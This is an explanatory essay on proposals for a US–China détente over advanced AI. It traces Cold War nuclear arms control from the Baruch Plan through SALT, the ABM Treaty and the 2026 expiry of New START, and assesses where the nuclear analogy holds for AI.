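# Détente over advanced AI: the nuclear comparison and the question of industrial scale

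## What is détente, and why is it proposed for AI?

Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between rival governments, which keep competing but use talks, agreed limits and crisis channels to reduce the risk of war. Historians also use the word for the period from the late 1960s to 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union managed their nuclear rivalry this way. They signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at a Moscow summit in 1972, while President Richard Nixon continued to compete with the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites this mix of cooperation and competition as a reason for optimism about the United States and China.

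Henry Kissinger ran much of that diplomacy as Nixon's national security adviser. In the last year of his life, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued for something comparable over artificial intelligence. Drawing on the nuclear record, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that two countries racing to build a dangerous technology can still find common interests. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, described a split between people who think nuclear analogies help explain AI competition and people who think they distract from what is new about AI. Readers need about a dozen terms to follow this debate, half from the Cold War and half from computing.

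### Terms from the Cold War

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because the tests were spreading radioactive fallout over their own citizens, but they continued testing underground.

Non-proliferation is the effort to stop weapons, or the means of making them, from spreading to more states or groups. Its centrepiece is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which, by Kissinger and Allison's count, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear arsenals. People in the AI debate often confuse non-proliferation with arms control, which restrains the rivals themselves. Non-proliferation mostly restrains everybody else, which is why Washington and Moscow could want it even when they agreed on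 little.

Deterrence requires no agreement. A state deters an attack by threatening harm out of proportion to anything the attacker could gain, and the attacker must believe the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Strategists speak of mutual assured destruction when both sides face that prospect.

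Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. During the Cold War, satellites did much of this checking by photographing missile sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance.

Confidence-building measures, which also matter for the events of 2026, lower the risk that rivals will misread each other but don't limit any weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the example of the Washington–Moscow hotline set up in 1963. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from miscalculating.

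### Terms from computing

Developers produce an AI model by training it, which means feeding it an enormous number of examples while an algorithm adjusts it when it makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the stage that needs the most computing takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. People in the field call the most capable models of the day frontier models.

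Training produces a set of weights, which are numbers, each the strength of one connection inside the model. The weights are stored in a file, so whoever has the file has the model and can copy it like any other file.

Inference is running the finished model to generate an answer to a person's question. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but the total cost grows with the number of users. The cost per question has also grown, because newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

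Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Compute is the input to AI that looks most like a nuclear plant, because the chips are housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Users of a closed model send their questions to the company's servers and never have the weights. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that people have already made. A determined user can also strip out the safeguards. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

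Distillation means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way by fine-tuning an existing model on as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push past the frontier, since it needs a teacher, but it can spread frontier abilities to other models. It works even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

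### Who is asking for a détente over AI

Kissinger and Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, which gave the two countries a narrow window in which to set guidelines. They asked President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping to meet privately around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each leader would tell the other how he judged the risks, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round of talks. The United States would also appoint a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. In the longer run, they wanted an international agency comparable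 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

Kissinger and Allison's article has "arms control" in its title but proposes no ceiling on any weapon or model, and its near-term requests are closer to confidence-building. They seem to have limited their proposals deliberately. They reject calls for a six-month pause, for abolishing AI and for a global regulator, arguing that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and they say that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival would use against its survival. They also concede that private companies lead in AI where governments led in nuclear technology, that AI is digital and hard to observe, and that it moves too quickly for negotiations that last decades. A year later, Allison (2024) restated the nuclear comparison but admitted that no one knows how likely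 the risks are or what to do about them.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published as the San Francisco summit met, questioned whether Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while running another one aimed at Beijing. Kissinger and Allison do not address this. The two nuclear powers they describe were keeping the bomb from third countries, whereas the United States is using chip controls to try to hold back the other AI power.

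Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, asks for much more than they did. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a working paper from June 2026, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and one between the United States and China, and proposes a settlement for each. The companies would sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two governments would move to a détente based on AI arms control, which he thinks China needs now because it is behind. Because the two countries dominate advanced AI, they would also act together to keep "Mythos-level models" from spreading, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

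Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It found a 27-year-old hole in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. Anthropic first gave access to some 50 large organisations so they could repair their systems. Ferguson also reports the company's estimate that open-source models, foreign programs and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months. That timeline makes his proposal harder to carry out, because a regime to contain such models would have to start very soon and stop people from publishing weights. His bargain among the American companies would help with part of that, but it would not bind Chinese developers, who are among the main publishers of open-weight models. He also does not explain how either government would check on the other.

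Kissinger's admirers are not the only ones who want some kind of joint restraint. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) appeals to the same record of rivals containing nuclear threats. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), arms control specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that a laboratory's decision on whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. If so, companies would have to take part too, because one company's release could undo what two presidents had agreed.

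### The argument from industrial scale

"Industrial scale" here means requiring facilities, power, supply chains and money that few states or firms can assemble and that are hard to hide. "AI-enabled weapons" is a loose category that includes software that breaks into computers, a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, and a drone that finds its own target.

1. Limits on nuclear weapons worked because bombs need large, visible plants. There were few such plants, and they turned out physical objects that an opponent could count.
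2. Some AI-enabled weapons may not need industrial scale.
3. Rivals who agree to limit a weapon of that sort cannot check whether the other side is keeping its word.
4. Nor can they stop third parties, whether small states, criminals or terrorists, from acquiring it.
5. So the United States and China could sign an agreement on such weapons, both mean to keep it, and still have no assurance about each other and no protection from anyone else.

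Kissinger and Allison come close to accepting the claim about nuclear plants (premise 1). Nuclear weapons took a complex infrastructure to make, they write, and "where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged." But a case in their own history doesn't fit a simple version of the claim. In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic weapons under a United Nations authority, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, refused, even though bomb plants were then about as large and as few as they would ever be. Visibility may have been necessary for limits, but it plainly wasn't enough. Elsewhere Kissinger and Allison give at least as much credit to fear, saying that each government restrained itself once it understood that it could not attack without being destroyed. If fear produced the limits, limits on AI could follow once both governments are frightened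 enough, but if the limits depended on visible plants, fear alone won't produce an agreement that either side can trust.

The bluntest case for premises 2 and 3 comes from a different Ferguson, the technology investor and documentary director Charles Ferguson. He argues against limits on AI and has a financial interest in it, with holdings that include Nvidia and many AI start-ups. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, lists the parts of an AI weapon as 3D printing, drone designs, explosives, chips and open-source models, all of which he says are already widespread and fairly easy to conceal. But he calls the view that drone warfare inherently favours the small "flatly wrong", and expects superpower status to require investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear complexes. Premise 2 therefore has to keep the word "some", because a government needs industry to direct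 hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, but someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers might not.

Niall Ferguson fears that AI will let rogue regimes, criminals and psychopaths make new kinds of lethal weapon, which makes sense only if they can do so without industrial scale. Yet his non-proliferation regime depends on the American and Chinese duopoly, which in turn depends on the chip factories, advanced lithography machines, electricity and up to $9 trillion of capital spending in five years that he lists as constraints on the race. The two positions are compatible if building a dangerous model requires industrial scale but using one does not. In that case, the regime depends on whether the builders can keep control of the finished model.

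Charles Ferguson considers reliable verification of compliance (premise 3) nearly impossible, because a government can hide or falsify software and training data, and because inspectors with access to a rival's AI systems would be very well placed to spy on them. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, agrees that verification is difficult. He contrasts counting missiles with "counting algorithms", where an inspector would also have to work out everything a given algorithm can do. He concludes that AI needs more inventive methods than arms control and that talks should begin at once. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) conclude that Beijing favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage from them. This claim about motive depends heavily on premise 3, since cheating would give Beijing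 an advantage only if the other side couldn't detect it. A defender of limits can reply that inspectors should count the chips and data centres behind frontier models, which are physical objects, rather than algorithms.

Charles Ferguson also holds that limits on AI would require universal compliance, which is premise 4 in its strongest form. The nuclear precedent suggests that this requirement is too strict. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, yet few people would call non-proliferation worthless. AI proliferation would be different, however, because each new nuclear state had to build or obtain a physical arsenal, whereas everyone who downloads a single published file of weights can use it. Sullivan treats the danger from third parties as a reason for diplomacy, because terrorists with AI would threaten both countries.

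Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion weighs mainly against limiting weapons and keeping them from others. It weighs much less against hotlines and incident notices, which work without verification or anyone else's compliance. Charles Ferguson himself accepts that the two governments may cooperate to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced after the September 2026 summit are modest measures of this kind, so War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building rather than arms control.

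## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to limit nuclear weapons?

The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. During those years, the United States conditionally offered to hand the technology to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1972, when each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles and ban nearly all defences against them. The plants that made the bombs were large in both periods, so something other than their size had to change before the two sides could agree.

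### The plan to own the atom

Some physicists wanted controls before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race would follow unless they informed the Soviet Union of the project and opened negotiations. He persuaded neither, and Roosevelt came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how quickly the idea entered official policy after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson then began work on the American position and gave the drafting to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

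*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, started from the premise that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so an inspector at a government's own plant would have to judge what the government meant to do with the output. The report therefore proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines, the refineries and every plant that could produce bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Governments could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. (Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is technically impossible, though people believed in it at the time.) This arrangement would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else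 found mining or enriching uranium would be breaking the agreement, whatever reason they gave.

The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would start the resulting arms race far ahead.

The harder problem was the order in which each side would give things up. Under the report's plan, the United States would release information in steps: enough science to judge the plan while the UN debated it, most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and bomb design last. The Authority would take physical control in a similar order, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by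 as much as a year. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, and it set no later date for stopping. Soviet readers would have noticed that their country had to open its uranium deposits early while the United States could keep adding to its stockpile.

Bernard Baruch made the offer even less attractive. President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan largely because Congress would accept him, but Baruch didn't want to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's report. The version he gave to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States offered nothing comparable at that point. It left mining and refining to private industry, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto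 in atomic matters. Zaidi and Dafoe call the opening survey a hidden American veto, because Washington could study the results and then abandon the process at little cost. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same complaint at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

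Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. Historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept this proposal. In December the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan effectively went no further.

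Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of the plan. He had committed to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

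But even a less suspicious Soviet leader might have refused the Baruch Plan, because inspectors would have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were, and the United States could have used that information to choose bombing targets. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum that Moscow accept the plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a structural obstacle that better diplomacy would not have removed, since monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have been intrusive enough to endanger the Soviet Union.

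American officials were not very eager to trade either. Many saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage, and those who expected the American lead to last had little reason to bargain it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need many years to catch up because it lacked the industry and uranium.

The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, even though the programme behind it was a huge industrial effort. It needed mines, reactors and tens of thousands of workers, and one historian estimates that it cost more than the American programme. American intelligence still misjudged how far it had got, which suggests that large plants are easy to find only if other countries have a way of looking for them. According to Maurer (2018), arms controllers of the 1940s thought they would need inspectors who were free to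 go anywhere, at any time, for any reason, but no Soviet government of that era was going to admit them.

### What had changed by 1972

Baruch warned in the speech presenting his plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best evidence on whether he was right. The United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev were closer to nuclear war than any leaders before or since. Both drew back, and within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and a test ban. But fear of war led to a Soviet build-up as well as talks. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again, and over the next decade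 the Soviet Union built the missiles to make sure of it.

The test ban of 1963, one of the first limits, covered only the kinds of tests that each side could detect from a distance. Years of talks on a complete ban had stalled over underground explosions, because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Washington wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious tremors a year, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. Tests in the air, under water and in space leave traces that other countries can detect without permission. Once the negotiators dropped underground testing from the agenda, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks. Both countries carried out more tests after the ban than before it, nearly all underground.

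Each side had meanwhile acquired a secure second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The United States got there first, with missiles in concrete silos and, from 1960, on submarines that an attacker couldn't find. The Soviet Union followed by about 1970. A country that secretly kept twenty bombs in 1946 while others disarmed would have dominated everyone else, but by 1972 hiding fifty extra missiles would have gained it almost nothing, since the other side's submarines could still destroy its cities. Satellites that might miss a few missiles were therefore good enough for verification.

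The two countries reached rough nuclear parity around the same time. The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1967, at 1,054, while the Soviet force grew from around 300 in 1966 to around 1,500 in 1972. The Americans still had far more bombers and about twice as many strategic warheads, so this was parity only in the sense that neither side could escape retaliation. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity in 1946, in conventional as well as nuclear forces, would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find. A deal between a country with bombs and one without always leaves one of them exposed during the handover, a problem that two countries with a thousand missiles each can avoid by agreeing to stop building more.

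Both governments also had reasons to save money. Richard Nixon was paying for the war in Vietnam, and his Safeguard missile-defence system survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. He had good reason to trade away a system that Congress might cancel anyway. The Soviet leadership wanted Western technology and food, and it bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop in the summer of 1972.

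Another factor was China, which had split from the Soviet Union around 1960 over doctrine and who should lead the communist world. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the Ussuri River, and Moscow faced the prospect of two nuclear-armed enemies. Moscow had been stalling on a summit with Nixon, but it invited him within weeks of Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971. Nixon deliberately visited Beijing first, in February 1972, three months before the Moscow summit.

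The two sides could agree to ceilings on missiles only because they could count them. The United States recovered its first satellite film of Soviet territory in August 1960. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, and by September, after more photographs, it had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. Silos were well suited to counting by satellite because they took many months to dig, the work was visible from orbit, and a finished silo could not be moved. Missile submarines were built in a handful of shipyards. Neither side had to admit inspectors, so the Soviet objection to them in 1946 no longer applied.

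### The bargain of May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. (A month earlier their governments had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors at all.)

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to defending two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos at least 1,300 kilometres away, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It banned nationwide defences and interceptors based at sea, in aircraft, in space or on vehicles. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the defences around Moscow, and the United States shut its only base, in North Dakota, within months of completing it.

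Missile defenses can encourage a first strike, which is why rivals might agree to ban them. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 are enough to wreck the attacker, so neither side attacks. If the attacker also has 100 working interceptors, it can stop the retaliation, and striking first in a crisis might seem worthwhile. The same interceptors would do little against a full attack by 1,000 missiles, so they are most useful to the side that shoots first. The other side will see this and build more missiles to restore its ability to retaliate. If a missile costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the defender must spend more than its rival to keep up.

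Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, put this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in 1967. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own people could be the problem. Historians still disagree about what changed Soviet minds over the next five years. The leadership may have accepted McNamara's logic, or it may have feared that American interceptors would be better than Soviet ones.

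The second agreement, the Interim Agreement usually known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62, but each had to retire older launchers to reach those totals. The agreement did not cover bombers, where the United States was well ahead.

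Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and the most effective critic of the talks, attacked the unequal totals and got Congress to insist on equality in any later treaty. The administration replied that it had given up nothing, since it had no plans to build more missiles during those five years and the Soviet Union had been adding roughly 200 silos a year. Both descriptions are accurate. The freeze stopped the kind of growth in which the Soviet Union was strongest but did not limit the technology in which the United States led.

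### What the ceilings missed

That technology was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and releases them one after another towards separate targets. The United States put three on each Minuteman III from 1970 and around ten on each submarine-launched Poseidon from 1971. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and its largest missile, the SS-18, eventually carried ten.

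SALT I counted launchers because analysts could see them in satellite photographs, which don't show how many warheads a missile in a silo carries. Between 1972 and 1980, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 to somewhere between 9,000 and 10,000, and Soviet warheads from about 2,500 to 6,000 or more (estimates differ), while the number of launchers barely changed. MIRVs, which let one missile carry several separately targeted warheads, also undid some of the stability that the ABM Treaty was meant to secure. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten several silos, and it is also a tempting target while it sits in its own silo.

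Verification was only part of the reason the two countries failed to ban MIRVs. In April 1970 the United States offered a ban if it could send inspectors to look at Soviet missiles, a condition it had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with the Americans, who had already tested MIRVs. A ban on flight tests was the only kind that each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory, but it would probably have had to come before the first American tests in 1968, and the Pentagon did not want one. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs when there was still time.

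SALT II got around the difficulty by counting every missile of a given type as having MIRVs if that type had ever been tested with them. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna in June 1979, after seven years of talks, but political conditions had worsened by then. The Soviet Union had backed the winning sides in Angola and Ethiopia. Jackson had tied Soviet trade privileges to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate, and Moscow had rejected the trade agreement in response. The United States had lost the listening posts from which it monitored Soviet missile tests in the Iranian revolution, which gave sceptical senators another objection. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, which it never held.

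### From the INF Treaty to the end of New START

| Treaty and year of signature | Main limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250; at most 1,320 with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | The Senate never voted on it; both sides kept roughly to it until 1986 |
| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces), 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
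| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | In force 1994 to 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Deeper cuts and no land-based missiles with MIRVs | Never took effect; Russia withdrew in 2002 |
| SORT, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, with few checks | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

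The INF Treaty grew out of a gap in SALT. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach every capital in Western Europe but whose range was too short for the SALT limits to apply. NATO responded by deploying American missiles in Europe, and when the first arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap the whole class of missiles and let American inspectors live outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. Inspection technology had improved since Stalin's day, but not nearly enough to explain the change; Gorbachev was also less afraid than Stalin of letting foreigners inspect Soviet sites.

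The large cuts came after détente, as the Cold War ended. By common estimates the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the decline to a series of bilateral agreements that both American parties supported, which is fair. But détente itself reduced very little, because its treaties set ceilings at or near what the two sides already had.

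The system of arms control treaties then broke down over about twenty years. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits.

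In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new, modernised one. The expiry left the two countries with no legally binding limits on their strategic forces. They had also had none on offensive weapons between 1977, when the Interim Agreement ran out, and 1994, when START I took effect. For much of that time, each government kept to unratified ceilings because the other did. *After New START* (2026) therefore isn't quite right, as far as offensive weapons are concerned, to describe the 2026 expiry as the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries had no binding limits.

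Something similar could in principle happen now. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, though within two weeks a senior State Department official denied that Washington had agreed to keep to the old limits. In August, Kommersant wrote in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026) that the two countries had lived without arms control for half a year.

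So far, the treaty has been replaced by a promise to talk. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. Its last item, after UN reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court, repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and commits the three countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, points out that the statement sets no deadline or format and does not commit the countries to a new treaty.

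The three governments also disagree about who should limit what. The United States wants any agreement to include China. China, which has a little over 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make deep cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Kremlin's spokesman said in October that talks with the United States must take account of the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

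The last treaty limiting nuclear forces has lapsed, even though those forces are more visible than they have ever been. In 2021, researchers outside government found about 300 new Chinese silos on commercial satellite images, which only two governments could have done in 1972.

### Fear, parity, money or politics?

Kissinger and Allison's emphasis on fear fits 1963 better than 1972. In the months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed to a hotline and a test ban, which demanded little of either side and did not limit the number of weapons. They agreed to missile ceilings only in 1972, when leaders were calmer. During the next major scare, in 1983, arms talks collapsed. Fear seems to have made governments willing to talk, but sometimes it led them to build more weapons instead.

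Parity explains the timing of SALT much better. It also fits the situation in 2026, when the country with the smallest of the three arsenals refuses a cap. It doesn't explain the test ban, which the two sides signed when the Americans were far ahead, presumably because that treaty didn't lock any country into its relative position.

Money mattered most for the ABM Treaty, which saved both countries the enormous cost of systems that might not have worked. It explains little about the freeze on launchers, since both governments spent what they saved, and more, on MIRVs and new submarines. Domestic politics can explain a good deal on the American side, such as why Truman chose Baruch, why Nixon wanted a summit in an election year, and why Carter lost SALT II. But the explanation differs each time, so it is more useful for understanding past decisions than for forecasting. Satellites don't explain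 the timing, because the Americans could count silos for a decade before anyone agreed to limit them. They did help determine what the nuclear agreements covered. The test ban of 1963 and the SALT ceilings on missiles applied to things that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The Biological Weapons Convention was an exception, since neither side could check the other's laboratories from outside.

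Critics at the time thought that SALT had only moved the competition elsewhere. Jackson, Ronald Reagan and Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, held that Moscow used détente to build heavier missiles and expand in Africa while Americans grew complacent. Soviet officials could have made similar complaints about American MIRVs and the opening to China. There is strong evidence that the competition did shift. Limits on launchers encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile, and because the limits covered only intercontinental missiles, they left room for the shorter-range SS-20. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that SALT did not reduce arsenals but defends it as groundwork for later treaties. This defence has some merit, because the negotiators of the 1980s inherited definitions and counting rules that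 had taken years to agree. But the later treaties also depended on Gorbachev, and nobody in 1972 could have counted on a leader like him coming to power.

The ABM Treaty is the hardest case for the critics. It covered every way of basing an interceptor, so neither country could switch to a close substitute, and for thirty years neither built a nationwide defence. Reagan's 1983 plan for defences in space seriously strained the treaty but led to no deployment. George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 mainly because he wanted interceptors against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty. Russia was a lesser concern.

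## Where does the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons hold, and where does it fail?

Anyone who hopes to limit AI as the two superpowers limited missiles in 1972 has to ask how much AI has in common with nuclear weapons. Some of the people who build AI think the two have a lot in common. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells his staff to read a history of the atomic bomb and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the wartime bomb project. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked about regulation. Both examples come from an essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs that Minval Politika published in Russian as *Foreign Affairs: Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The Problem of the Analogy between Nuclear Weapons and AI", 2026).

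American officials often prefer to compare AI development to an earlier part of nuclear history, the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". So people use the nuclear comparison to argue both for inspectors and for acquiring advanced AI first.

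| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | One bomb can destroy a city | Forecasts run from local damage to human extinction | Possibly |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every industry and public service | Barely |
| Ownership | Governments own every weapon | Private companies own most leading models | No |
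| Speed of change | New weapons take years | New models appear within months | No |
| Shared evidence of danger | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and some 2,000 tests | Test results, and incidents that did limited damage | Not yet |
| Scarcity of inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, but also ideas that spread freely | In part |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them | No |
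| Possession or use | Possession alone changes how other states behave | Quality and use matter more | Mostly not |

The main argument for the comparison is the scale of possible harm. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the worst AI harms are still forecasts, unlike the documented harm from nuclear weapons. McNamara notes that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence and worry more about failures in the infrastructure that AI runs.

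AI would also cause harm less directly. A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model enables others to do harm later. Gibbons still thinks the parallel is useful in one respect, because in both cases a single person makes a decision that could affect millions. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees a similar unease about the power of AI executives.

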